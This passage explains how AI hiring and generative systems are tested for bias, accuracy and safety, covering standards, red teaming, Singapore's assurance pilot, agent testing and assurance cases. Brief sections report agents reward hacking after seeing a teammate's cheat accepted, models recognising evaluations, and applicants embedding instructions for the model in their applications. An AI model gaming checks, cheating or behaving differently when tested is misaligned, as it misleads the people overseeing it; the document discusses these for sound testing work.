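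| Both sexes | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 120 of 400 |

Women aged 40 and over are selected at half the rate of younger women, an impact ratio of 0.50, but separate tests by sex and by age show no gap.

Splitting the applicants can also make a gap disappear. Suppose the 200 men and 200 women in the original example had applied for two different jobs:

| | Men selected | Women selected |
|---|---|---|
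| Job A | 54 of 150 (36%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Job B | 6 of 50 (12%) | 22 of 150 (15%) |
| Both jobs | 60 of 200 (30%) | 42 of 200 (21%) |

Women have the higher selection rate for each job but the lower rate overall, because most of them applied for the job with fewer places. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and TR 24027 lists it among the sources of bias in data. The University of California, Berkeley, for example, admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied for graduate study in autumn 1973. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell compared applicants within each department in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975) and found a small bias in favour of women. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

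The more detailed comparison is not always the right one. Comparing applicants for the same job makes sense if women chose job B freely. But if the vendor's software had recommended job B to women more often than to men, that comparison would hide the software's contribution to the gap.

Detailed comparisons can also leave too few people in each group. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and three age bands make 30 groups, so 400 applicants leave an average of about 13 in each. Suppose the group with the highest selection rate has a rate of 30%, and the tool selects two people from a group of ten. The smaller group's impact ratio is 0.67, but it would be 1.00 if the tool selected one more person. As with the licence check, the sample is too small to be conclusive. Merging small groups makes the ratios more stable but may hide the groups with the worst results. The employer could instead collect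 several years of applications, but the vendor will have changed the model during that time.

### When nobody recorded the applicants' sex

Many vendors leave sex and ethnicity out of the data to keep the tool from using them. This does not remove bias, because the model may pick up the same information from what TR 24027 calls proxy variables, such as a university, a postcode or a title like "Mrs". Leaving them out also makes bias harder for a tester to detect.

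The ISO/IEC specification separates the data the model uses from the data the tester uses. If a group is identifiable from the available data but the training records do not label it, the organisation has to supply the label as metadata for data quality checks. Its example is a credit-rating system that does not use gender in training but keeps it on record for bias tests. The vendor of the ranking tool could keep applicants' answers about sex and ethnicity in a separate file that the scoring model never reads.

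Some applicants will not answer, and those who do may differ from those who don't. A tester could guess the missing information from names, but errors tend to make the groups' selection rates look more alike. In the hiring example, if the tester assigned a quarter of the men and a quarter of the women to the wrong sex at random, the apparent selection rates would be 27.75% and 23.25%. The impact ratio would rise from 0.70 to 0.84, and the tool would pass the four-fifths rule because of the tester's mistakes. An audit based on guessed groups should report how accurate the guesses are.

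### Treating bias

Both ISO/IEC documents describe ways to treat bias in the data, the model and its outputs. The vendor could add records from a group with too few examples, or give those records more weight. It could train the model to reduce both its errors and a chosen measure of bias, as in TS 12791's example of training for accurate predictions and a higher average impact ratio. After training, the vendor could set a different cut-off score for each group.

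Before applying any of these methods, someone must choose a measure. A model trained to improve the impact ratio may end up with unequal true positive rates, for the reasons given above. Some methods may also be unlawful in hiring. US federal law, for example, prohibits employers from using different cut-off scores by race or sex in employment tests. The specification lists technical options, so an employer still needs legal advice on which ones it can use.

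TS 12791 recommends using several measures, with separate results for each group, partly to prevent gaming. A vendor that reports only the impact ratio could raise it by selecting unqualified women, but the false positive rates would reveal this.

### What the standards require

| Document | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Technical report, for information | Published November 2021 |
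| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Technical specification, with requirements | Published October 2024 |
| IEEE 7003 | Standard on algorithmic bias | Published January 2025 |
| prEN 18283 | Draft European standard | Draft dated November 2026 |

TR 24027 gives formulas for several measures of bias but doesn't set a limit on how large a gap between groups is acceptable. It advises organisations to set that limit themselves before testing, and to choose which groups and measures they will use.

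TS 12791 turns much of this advice into requirements. According to its final draft, an organisation must set its acceptance criteria before it evaluates the system, justify them in writing and express any criteria for outputs as numbers. It must also document why it chose its measures. If the system works better for some groups than for others, the organisation has to tell the relevant stakeholders and explain the difference. It must name the stakeholders who took part in the decisions, and those stakeholders must indicate whether they are satisfied with how the system operates.

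The specification also helps buyers by requiring producers to share information about aspects of a system that can affect unwanted bias, subject to legal requirements. Producers must disclose and justify how much they withhold. The employer could ask the vendor for results by group and, if the vendor refuses, for its reasons in writing.

As under ISO/IEC 42001, the organisation chooses the measure and the limit. The tool in the example would pass if the vendor required similar true positive rates for men and women, and fail if the vendor required an impact ratio of at least 0.80. An assessor can check that the justification predates the test, which at least makes it harder for a vendor to try every measure and report the most flattering one.

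Agarwal and Nene describe TEC 57050:2023, a standard from India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre, as a framework that includes certification and is used to assess and rate the fairness of AI systems. A rating makes products easier to compare, but whoever designs it has to decide which measures count toward it.

IEEE 7003 is about processes. It includes criteria for selecting the data used to check for bias, and guidelines for setting and communicating the limits within which an algorithm is valid (IEEE, 2025). It also covers how to prevent users from misreading results, such as mistaking a correlation for a cause. Its central document is a "bias profile", which records decisions about bias during a system's life. IEEE's working group on the standard distinguishes productive bias, which the developer wants, from harmful bias that contributes to inequality. For the ranking tool, the profile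 could record why the vendor gives weight to recent experience and what it did about applicants returning from a career break.

None of these published documents settles what European law will require. CEN-CENELEC (2024) adopted TS 12791 in Europe, but the catalogue entry does not link it to any directive or regulation. *Standardised bias?*, an article on the role of European standards bodies in the AI Act, stresses that TS 12791 is a specification and not a standard. The European standard on bias will be EN 18283, which Portail Qualité still listed as under development in July 2026. DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026) lists an English draft dated November 2026.

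That draft covers bias in data and bias from design choices, such as the choice of algorithm. It also covers bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification of the AI system". This wording suits the ordinary case, in which the vendor wants a fair tool and has to find out whether it has one, but it is less helpful when the specification itself is the problem. For example, if the vendor and the employer both decided that a career break should lower an applicant's score, the resulting gap between men and women would follow from their specification.

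## How are generative models and AI agents tested?

A tester can compare the ranking tool's licence checks with the correct answers and count the tool's selections by group. The tool's summaries are harder to test. Two good recruiters may summarise the same application very differently, so the tester has no single correct summary to compare with the tool's.

Suppose the vendor also adds an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by taking actions. The agent looks up nursing licences in the official register, emails applicants and books interviews. A recruiter may notice a mistake in a summary, but the agent can send a rejection email by mistake before anyone checks it.

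### Marking open-ended text

Testers usually replace the model answer with a rubric, which lists what a good answer must and must not contain. The wording of the rubric can change the result. AI Verify Foundation (2025), a non-profit arm of a Singapore government agency, notes that a "faithfulness" score can mean that the source supports the output, or only that the source does not contradict it. If a summary says an applicant speaks French but the application never mentions languages, the summary fails under the first meaning and passes under the second.

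Weighting matters too. A summary with nine of ten facts right scores 90%, but the tenth may be that the nurse's licence has expired.

Results also depend on how the tester phrases the request to the model. In 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested one model together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that small differences in test design could change the results. *Best Practice* (2026), from the same network under its new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to mark all outputs with the same criteria and graders, but is more flexible about prompts. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do may adjust the prompt for each model, but should document every change. The employer only needs to know how well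 the tool works as sold, so it should test the tool on its own applications with the vendor's prompts.

### When a model does the marking

Recruiters could mark a few hundred summaries by hand, but probably not after every update. Testers therefore often use another language model to grade the summaries. It receives the application, the summary and the rubric, and returns a mark.

The grader makes mistakes of its own, which can distort the result badly when faults are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 summaries contain a serious error. The grader catches 40 of them, but it also flags 57 of the 950 good summaries, or 6%. It reports a fault rate of 9.7% when the true rate is 5%, and most of the summaries it flags are fine. A tester who knows the grader's error rates can correct for them:

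true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

This gives (0.097 − 0.06) / (0.80 − 0.06) = 0.05. But the tester needs people to mark some of the same summaries to learn the catch rate and the false alarm rate. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to check automated scores against human judgement on a representative sample. Here, a random sample of 200 summaries would contain only about ten faulty ones, too few to measure the catch rate precisely, so the tester might also plant some known errors.

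The Network warns that automation can push evaluators towards measuring whatever a machine can score easily. For example, an automated grader can reliably check the dates in a summary, so a tester may measure those and never ask whether the summary represents the applicant fairly.

### Red teaming

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. Red teaming is a structured attempt to make a system fail or cause harm, in which testers adapt their approach as they learn how the system reacts. ISO and IEC are developing two documents about these methods in the series that includes TS 42119-2.

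| | TS 42119-7 | TS 42119-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | All types of AI | Systems that turn text prompts into text |
| Method | Red teaming | Quality assessment, including safety, by red teaming and other methods |
| Content | Guidance | Requirements and guidance |
| Documentation | How to record and report findings | How to interpret results and document them |

A catalogue entry from the Serbian standards institute, *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* (ISS, 2025), shows that the red teaming project joined the committee's work programme in April 2025. ISO lists the text-systems document at the same early stage, with a working group's draft ready. Neither document has been published, so a laboratory cannot yet claim to follow either.

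BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, the proposal for the text-systems document, limits red teaming to attacks through prompts, which excludes attacks such as data poisoning, where someone corrupts the training records. It also rules out technical minimums, such as a required number of prompts, so a laboratory that tries 50 prompts could conform as well as one that tries 50,000. The document covers only text, so an agent that books interviews would need further tests of its actions.

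The red teaming document will cover planning, execution and reporting. For the ranking tool, the plan would first define what counts as a failure, such as an applicant raising their own score by writing instructions to the model in their application. The plan would also specify the version under test, the time available and how much the testers may know about the system. The testers should use a copy of the tool with invented applicants, so that no real applicant is rejected because of the test.

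The team needs people who have attacked language models before, and recruiters, who would recognise a misleading summary that looks fine to an engineer. Someone other than the attackers should decide which outputs count as failures. A manager at the vendor has to take responsibility for the findings, or nobody will fix the problems.

A red team's report should give the input, output, version, severity and number of attempts for each finding. The number of attempts matters because an attack that works once in 100 attempts has a 63% chance of working at least once for someone who tries it 100 times. Testers often summarise their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) caution in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* that this rate applies to one session and that an auditor may be unable to reproduce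 it. The rate also depends on which attacks the team thought of. If a red team finds no weakness, the system may still have one that the team did not find in the time it had.

### Seventeen applications in Singapore

The Global AI Assurance Pilot shows in unusual detail how firms test generative AI. The AI Verify Foundation and its parent, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched it in February 2025. They brought together 17 organisations that used generative AI and 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the participants came from Singapore and the rest from eight other places, including Britain, Germany and the United States. The testers had to be external and had to test the whole application, not just the model inside it.

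| Application | Tester | Main concern | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkmate: scam and fact checker | Advai | Attackers get a fraud labelled as genuine | Red teaming, with knowledge of each step |
| Fourtitude: customer service chatbot | AIDX | Offence to Malaysian religious, cultural or racial sensitivities | Red teaming for that setting |
| Synapxe: health chatbot | AIDX | Content that could harm users' wellbeing | Content safety benchmarks |
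| Mind Interview: scores for job candidates | Fairly AI | Unfair bias | Invented candidates |
| NCS: coding assistant | Parasoft | Poor or insecure code | Checks against coding standards |
| Standard Chartered: emails to wealth clients | PwC | Breaches of rules on investment advice | Rates of invention and contradiction |
| Changi General Hospital: report summaries | Softserve | Wrong facts or follow-up advice | Past records |
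| Changi Airport: visitor chatbot | PRISM Eval, Guardrails AI | Toxic content, refusal of proper questions | Thousands of attacks, simulated visitors |
| Tookitaki: anti-money-laundering assistant | Resaro | Wrong amounts, dates or names | 100 queries with deliberate errors |
| Unique: investment research | QuantPi | Irrelevant search results | Measures of the search step |
| A manufacturer: staff knowledge bot | Vulcan | Leaks of confidential material | Attempts to extract it |

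In the other six cases, AIDX and Aiquris tested ultra mAInds' search platform, Knovel tested an assistant at the Singapore agency HTX, and LatticeFlow tested an investment tool at a financial firm. PwC tested a chatbot for staff at the bank UOB, Resaro tested a confidential application at the drug company MSD, and Verify AI tested a road safety chatbot.

Inaccurate or incomplete output was the most common concern (15 cases), followed by unsafe content and breaches of rules specific to the use case (nine each) and unfair bias (five). Ten cases used simulated situations, nine used test data made for the application, seven used red teaming and five used standard benchmarks. Language models graded the output in 13 or 14 cases and human reviewers in about as many; the AI Verify Foundation's table and text give slightly different counts.

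At Changi General Hospital, Softserve compared the final advice with a doctor's answer and also checked the facts that the model had extracted from the medical reports. It then fed those facts through the decision tree in the medical guideline to see what the advice should have been. If the advice was wrong, the hospital could tell whether the model had misread the report or misapplied the guideline. The vendor of the ranking tool could do the same by checking the summary and the score separately.

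The most common difficulty was finding or generating suitable test data, which was a problem in 13 of the 17 cases. Five cases had problems with access to the application or its speed, and five with confidentiality, privacy or security. In four cases participants could not see enough of what happened inside the application, in four they needed more time from human experts, and in three they struggled to get repeatable results. Participants also spent so long deciding what to test that they had little time left for testing. Many cases took 50 to 100 hours of work in total.

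Most testers ran only a few hundred test cases. The chance of seeing at least one failure in n independent tries, when the true failure rate is p, is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 300 tries, a tester has a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs 1% of the time, but only a 26% chance if it occurs 0.1% of the time. In a contribution to the pilot's report, Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI writes that catching a 0.01% failure with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts. But by the calculation used above, 10,000 prompts give a 63% chance, and 99.99% would take about 92,000.

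The pilot is good evidence about how testers work and the obstacles they face. Because the organisers did not ask for the test results, it does not show how many of the 17 applications were safe or accurate.

### A hiring tool under test

One of the pilot's cases resembles the ranking tool. Mind Interview, a Taiwanese company, sells software that scores candidates' answers to an employer's top three interview questions. AI Verify Foundation's *AI-enabled Candidate Screening and Evaluation (HR)* (2025) describes how Fairly AI tested the software. The testers created candidates who differed in sex and race but gave the same answers, compared their scores, and required an impact ratio of at least 80%. They repeated the scoring and used statistics to calculate the minimum number of runs.

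Testing a hiring tool with invented candidates who give identical answers shows whether a candidate's stated sex or race changes the score. But real candidates give different answers, and this test will not reveal whether the tool marks down phrases that second-language speakers use. The vendor would also need to compare real selection rates, as New York's bias audits require.

The quality tests were less demanding. Good sample answers had to score above the mean and bad ones below it, so if the mean was 50, a tool that gave every good answer 51 and every bad one 49 would pass. Fairly AI also compared the scores with those from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, but agreement between two models doesn't show that either is right.

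Security was out of scope because the employer uses the algorithm internally. That reasoning is doubtful, since candidates write the text it reads, and one could include instructions to the model.

### The Starter Kit

The pilot contributed to IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines for applications built on large language models (LLMs). The consultation draft covered four risks: invented or inaccurate output, undesirable content, data leakage and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. Version 1.0, from January 2026, adds a fifth, bias in decision making.

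An organisation first decides which risks apply and sets a threshold for each. It then tests the application's output, and also individual components such as filters when it needs to find the source of a problem. Finally, it compares the results with the thresholds. For bias, the Kit combines a statistical comparison across groups with a test that changes selected attributes, which covers the gap in the Mind Interview tests.

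Like the ISO/IEC documents, the Kit leaves the organisation to set its own pass mark. IMDA recommends public benchmarks for some common situations but none for bias or data leakage, because these depend too much on the application.

Moonshot, the AI Verify Foundation's free testing software, can run the tests in the foundation's Starter Kit. In the example in *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, the user picks a data disclosure test, chooses the number of prompts and gets a grade from A to E, with a language model as the judge. An A from 20 prompts is much weaker evidence than an A from 2,000, so buyers need to know how many prompts were used as well as the grade.

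According to the OECD, the pilot's organisers launched a Global AI Assurance Sandbox in July 2025, which continues to match users of generative AI with testers.

### Testing what an agent does

Only three of the pilot's 17 applications used a language model to direct an agent's work. Agents are harder to test because one job takes many steps. If the interview agent needs ten steps to process an applicant, gets each step right 98% of the time, and makes errors independently, it will get all ten right for about 82% of applicants (0.98¹⁰). An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes will do better, and one that builds on an early mistake may do worse.

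Testers can't judge an agent by its final result alone. The agent might book an interview with a licensed nurse without opening the register, just by guessing correctly. To notice this, testers need a log of each action. They also need a sandbox, here a closed copy of the email system, calendar and register where mistakes do no harm. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science left agents out of its guide partly because of such complications.

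Vendors can report an agent's success rate in ways that sound alike but mean very different things. If an agent completes a job correctly in 90% of runs, the chance that at least one of three independent runs succeeds is 99.9%, but the chance that all three succeed is 73%. The first figure is useful to a programmer who can discard bad attempts, but an employer using the agent to send emails needs the second, because emails can't be reliably recalled once sent.

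An agent that passes tests alone may also fail when it works with other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this. So if the vendor uses one agent to check licences and another to book interviews, testing each separately gives poor evidence of how they behave together. The tester should run them together and, in some runs, add an agent that marks licences as checked without checking them.

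### What a high score can hide

Two summarising tools could both be right 97% of the time, but one always fails on the same 3% of applications, perhaps those with an unusual layout, while the other fails at random. A single run gives both the same score, but over ten runs the first tool summarises 97% of applications correctly all ten times, and the second only 74%. The vendor can look for the cause of the first tool's errors, whereas chance determines which applicants get an accurate summary from the second.

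Repeated runs do not replace new test cases, however. If a tester summarises each of 100 applications ten times, the 1,000 outputs carry less information than 1,000 different applications would. A common approximation is:

effective number of cases = outputs / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of runs per application, and r is the correlation between the results for the same application. With r = 0.5, the 1,000 outputs provide about as much information as 182 independent cases. The American standards agency, NIST, worked on the same problem in NIST AI 800-3. It applied a more flexible statistical method to 22 leading models on three benchmarks and found that in many cases the method measured the uncertainty of scores more precisely than current techniques.

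Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Developers have reported that some models show signs of recognising an evaluation, such as mentioning it in their written reasoning. These signs make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in use, although they do not prove that a model behaved better because it recognised the test. Reading the written reasoning is an imperfect check because the reasoning does not always reflect what led the model to its answer.

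The interview agent would easily recognise a test in which the applicants had names like "Test Person 1". The tester should use realistic applications and, once the agent is in service, compare its logs with the test results. If the agent opened the register for every applicant in the test but for only nine in ten in service, the test result no longer matches how the product behaves.

### NIST's drafts

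NIST has published several drafts on evaluation in 2026, all for voluntary use. The first, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, came out in January and covers language models and agents. It explains how to choose objectives and benchmarks, run the tests and report the results. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* followed in August with a four-stage method for organisations that need an assessment of their own. ("TEVV" stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) The organisation decides what it wants to know, then combines several test events and tools to produce data on it. For example, an employer might combine a benchmark of summaries, a red teaming exercise and a trial with its recruiters.

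The November drafts use "SI", for "super intelligence", where earlier ones had "AI". NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) classifies attacks on agents and ways to limit them, which would give red teams a common vocabulary for their reports. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) covers studies of how much a system improves what people can do, compared with their usual methods. For the ranking tool, an uplift study would measure whether recruiters choose better nurses with the tool than without it, which tests of the tool alone cannot show.

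Another weakness of public benchmarks is that the questions may be in a model's training data. Bordoloi (2026), in *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*, reports that NIST has begun to test models on data their developers cannot see, starting with image analysis. For agents, NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* promotes the development of industry-led standards and open protocols, but it does not provide a test that a vendor can pass.

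### AIUC-1: an audit with repeated tests

AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, already offers certification. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up whose business includes insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. Its requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Some are controls like those in ISO/IEC 42001, such as plans for dealing with failures. Others require third parties to test the agent itself, for example to see whether it invents facts, produces harmful output or misuses its tools. A certificate lasts a year, and the holder must repeat the technical tests at least every three months to keep it.

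This combination suits a vendor that releases several versions between the yearly audit visits under ISO/IEC 42001. Quarterly tests reduce the time a new version can run untested, but a version released the day after a test could still run for three months before the next one.

The company has a reason to want demanding tests because it could lose money when a certified agent it insures causes damage. But it also earns more if more firms seek certificates. Before relying on a certificate, the employer should ask for the latest quarterly results, the number of test cases behind them and the version of the agent tested.

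## How are ethical judgements and test results combined?

Suppose a laboratory finds that the ranking tool selects qualified men and women at similar rates, but a panel of nurses objects that the employer counts anyone with a long career break as unqualified. The employer needs both findings to judge whether the tool treats applicants fairly. *Auditing of AI* (2024) introduces a collection of articles on AI audits, including work on how broad ethical risk assessment and narrow tests for bias complement each other. An assurance case puts both kinds of evidence into one argument, so an outsider can see how they support a claim and where the support is weak.

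### The parts of an assurance case

An assurance case has a top claim, an argument, evidence and assumptions. For a railway signal, the top claim might be that the signal is safe enough for a particular line. The argument divides this claim into smaller ones, such as "the signal turns red when its power fails", until each is narrow enough for a test report or other evidence to support it. The author also states the assumptions, such as "no train on the line exceeds 160 km/h", so that if the railway later buys faster trains, readers can see which part of the case to redo.

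*Ethical Assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2021) sets out a six-step method from safety engineering. The steps are to state a claim, define its terms, choose a way to argue for it, explain why that way is sound, work out the argument in detail and attach the evidence. The explanation is easy to leave out. For example, an argument that a product is safe because the company has controlled every hazard on its list also needs a reason to believe that the list is complete.

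Many authors draw the assurance case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which the University of York developed in the 1990s. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, trace it to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of informal argument. An assurance case gives good reasons to believe its top claim, but unlike a mathematical proof, it can be undermined by new evidence.

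ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2, the international standard for assurance cases, sets minimum requirements for their structure and contents but does not prescribe a notation. A case must include claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions, but the standard sets no requirements for their quality. A case with a poor argument and an irrelevant test report could therefore conform.

### From nuclear safety to ethics

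Assurance cases about safety are called safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces their formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The British offshore industry adopted them after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. Safety cases suit regulation in which the regulator sets a goal and the operator has to argue that its plant meets it. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation.

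Burr and Leslie extend the method to claims about fairness, accountability, sustainability and other ethical goals, and call the result "ethical assurance". They think that documents such as datasheets, which describe training data, are useful but not nearly enough. Audits tend to come too late, after developers have made the important choices. A team that starts its case early has to decide what fairness means for its product, and what evidence would support a claim of fairness, while it can still change the design. Burr and Leslie also want the people affected to take part. They argue that a case made without these people lacks moral legitimacy and invites the charge of "ethics washing", or using talk of ethics to look good.

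The Alan Turing Institute, the British research institute where both authors worked, offers free software for this purpose, the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance platform. A user writes a goal such as "the tool's rankings are fair", adds narrower claims about the tool or the project, and links evidence to each one. Users can also share cases for others to comment on or adapt. The software helps people organise an argument, but they still have to judge whether it is a good one.

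### Benefit, harm, autonomy and justice

Porter and colleagues offer a reusable template for ethical cases. Its top claim is that using a system for a given purpose, in a given setting, is ethically acceptable. They define "acceptable" to mean that the people affected could not reasonably reject the decision to use the system. An objection must be reasonable to count, because someone will object to almost any system.

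The template has four main principles, adapted from medical ethics: the system should benefit people, avoid unjustified harm, respect their autonomy, and distribute all of this fairly. Transparency is a supporting principle, because nobody can judge the other four without information. The team lists the benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy for each group. Porter and colleagues use an imaginary service of driverless taxis as their example, for which the lists might include:

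| Group | Benefits | Risks | Limits on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Easier and perhaps cheaper travel | Injury, loss of privacy | The taxi may pick up strangers they would not choose to ride with |
| Pedestrians and residents | Safer streets, cleaner air | Injury, being filmed | They may have no chance to refuse |
| Human taxi drivers | None, unless someone compensates them | Loss of work | They may have little say in the decision |

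The team then looks at the columns together. No group should bear only risks, and a group with many risks and little benefit should receive compensation. In the example, the taxi drivers would need compensation, such as retraining or other work. The team also checks that the service does not entrench existing inequality, for instance by being hard for disabled people to use.

Finally, the team and the people affected discuss the whole distribution using reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls. They go back and forth between their intuitions about the case, ethical principles, and technical, legal and financial facts, and propose changes until everyone can accept the result without an unpalatable compromise. For the taxis, the residents might agree if the council published air quality data and reconsidered the service whenever air quality fell below an agreed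 level.

A powerful company could dominate this discussion. Porter and colleagues suggest that participants imagine not knowing their own position in society, another idea from Rawls. An auditor can't check whether a taxi company's managers really did this, but can check whether any taxi drivers attended, what they objected to and what happened next.

This template is stricter than IEEE 7000 and ISO/IEC 42005, which let the organisation decide how much harm is acceptable, because it does not allow any group to bear risks without benefits. Porter and colleagues work on the assumption that if the team cannot correct such an imbalance, nobody should deploy the system. The earlier example of a tool that screens out likely union members would fail, because those applicants would risk rejection and get nothing in return. But the result depends on how the team defines the groups. If the team counted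 all applicants as one group, it could say that they benefit from faster decisions.

Critics such as Munn argue that principles like these are too vague to guide anyone, remote from engineers' daily work and impossible to enforce. The template partly addresses the vagueness by defining its terms and giving conflicts between principles a specific place in the argument. Regulators or customers would have to enforce the principles. Porter and colleagues leave open how to measure a benefit's importance and how much risk of psychological harm or discrimination is tolerable. They describe the template through an invented case, so it is not known whether real teams would reach agreement using it.

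### Z-Inspection

Z-Inspection is a method in which a team from several disciplines assesses an AI system. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) divides it into three phases: set up, assess and resolve. In the set-up phase, the organisers assemble the team and agree on the scope. The team then works through scenarios of how people would use the system. It examines the developers' claims about the system and the arguments and evidence for them. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) explains that the team relates the problems it finds to ethical principles, including the EU High-Level Expert Group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI, and recommends ways to deal with those problems.

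The team looks especially for tensions, where serving one value harms another. For the ranking tool, a detailed explanation of each score would help rejected applicants, but might also help others write applications that exploit the tool. *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (2025) values the method for revealing tensions that a tick-box exercise would hide. According to *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026), the process also exposes the assessors' own assumptions, but does not address legal compliance in detail.

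One completed assessment concerned software in Copenhagen that listens to emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher when it detects a possible cardiac arrest. Blomberg and colleagues (2019) tested the software on past calls. It recognised 84% of cardiac arrests, compared with 73% for the dispatchers, but only 21% of its alerts were correct, compared with 33% of the dispatchers' own suspicions. In a later randomised trial, dispatchers recognised 93% of cardiac arrests with the alerts and 91% without them, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

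*On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari et al., 2021) describes the assessment. The independent team included philosophers, social scientists and policy makers as well as technical, legal and medical experts. They were concerned that the training data might not cover enough languages, accents and ways of speaking, so the software could work less well for some callers. They also found it unclear how much dispatchers should rely on an alert, and dispatchers could not see the reasons behind it. These questions matter for interpreting the trial because even an accurate alert does not help if the dispatcher has good reason to distrust it.

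The assessment led to recommendations for the people responsible for the system, but Zicari and colleagues do not report any resulting changes to the software. The case is therefore better evidence that a mixed team can find problems than that the method fixes them. *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* reports that the method has improved healthcare systems' alignment with ethical principles and increased stakeholders' trust. Comparing these systems with similar ones that did not go through the process would make that claim more convincing.

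A team can also use the method before a system is finished. In *Co-design for Trustworthy AI*, it helped the stakeholders of a tool that predicts type 2 diabetes from genetic data examine their initial design decisions. Changes take less work at that stage than when dispatchers rely on the software.

### A small case for the ranking tool

The employer could build an assurance case about how the ranking tool treats men and women who apply for nursing posts:

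| Part | Content | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Version 12 of the tool treats men and women fairly when the employer uses it to choose nurses for interview. | Claims A, B and C, **plus a judgement that together they amount to fairness** |
| Claim A | A qualified woman's chance of selection is less than five percentage points below a qualified man's. | A test in which the tool selected 610 of 1,000 qualified men and 600 of 1,000 qualified women |
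| Claim B | The criteria for "qualified" are relevant to nursing and do not penalise people for time spent caring for relatives. | A consultation with 15 nurses and two union representatives |
| Claim C | The employer will notice and respond if the gap grows. | A monitoring plan |
| Assumptions | The test applications resemble future ones. Recruiters use the list in the same way for men and women. | None yet |

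The observed gap in claim A is one percentage point. An approximate 95% upper bound on the true gap is:

0.01 + 1.645 × √(0.61 × 0.39 / 1,000 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 1,000) = 0.046

This is 4.6 percentage points, so the test supports the claim. The earlier hiring calculation, with equal rates among only 170 qualified applicants, would not have ruled out a gap of almost 13 points.

The employer held the consultation for claim B before the test. The nurses objected to counting people with more than a year's career break as unqualified, and the employer dropped the rule. The testers then had to relabel the past applications. If the consultation had come after the test, the employer would have had to discard the result. The case should also record how the employer chose the 17 participants and whether anyone disagreed.

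The only evidence for claim C is the employer's plan to recalculate the gap after every update and every three months. If the employer has 100 qualified men and 100 qualified women each quarter, and the tool selects 60% of both groups on average, women's selection rate will still fall at least five points below men's about once a year by chance alone. The plan should therefore require recruiters to investigate a gap of this size before concluding that the tool has become unfair. After a year, the employer can replace the plan in the case with records of what it found and did.

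No test can establish the judgement in the top row. A reader could accept all three claims and still think the tool unfair, because they believe fairness requires equal selection rates for men and women overall, whatever their qualifications. Another might argue that fair treatment includes giving rejected applicants a reason. The employer should record who made the judgement, why they considered equal chances for qualified applicants sufficient, and what the objections were. Otherwise, the precise figure of 4.6 points could make the whole case look more certain than it is.

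### Can a case just confirm what its author believes?

People who write an assurance case usually want its top claim to be true, so they may search for evidence that supports it and stop once every box in the diagram has some. Feakins and colleagues call it "paper safety" when a case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that merely confirms a decision.

This has happened with fatal results. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer had recently completed a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the case had missed key dangers and that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for decades. The case left about 40% of its listed hazards "open".

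Confidence in a case is also hard to express as a number. Suppose the employer is 90% sure of each of claims A, B and C. If the claims are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.9³, or 73%. If they are not, it could be from 70% to 90%. Neither calculation allows for a fourth claim that the author forgot, or for disagreement over what fairness means. Graydon and Holloway (2017), two researchers at NASA, reviewed proposed methods for calculating confidence in such arguments and showed that they can give implausible results. A reviewer will usually learn more by asking which claim is weakest and what would happen if it were false.

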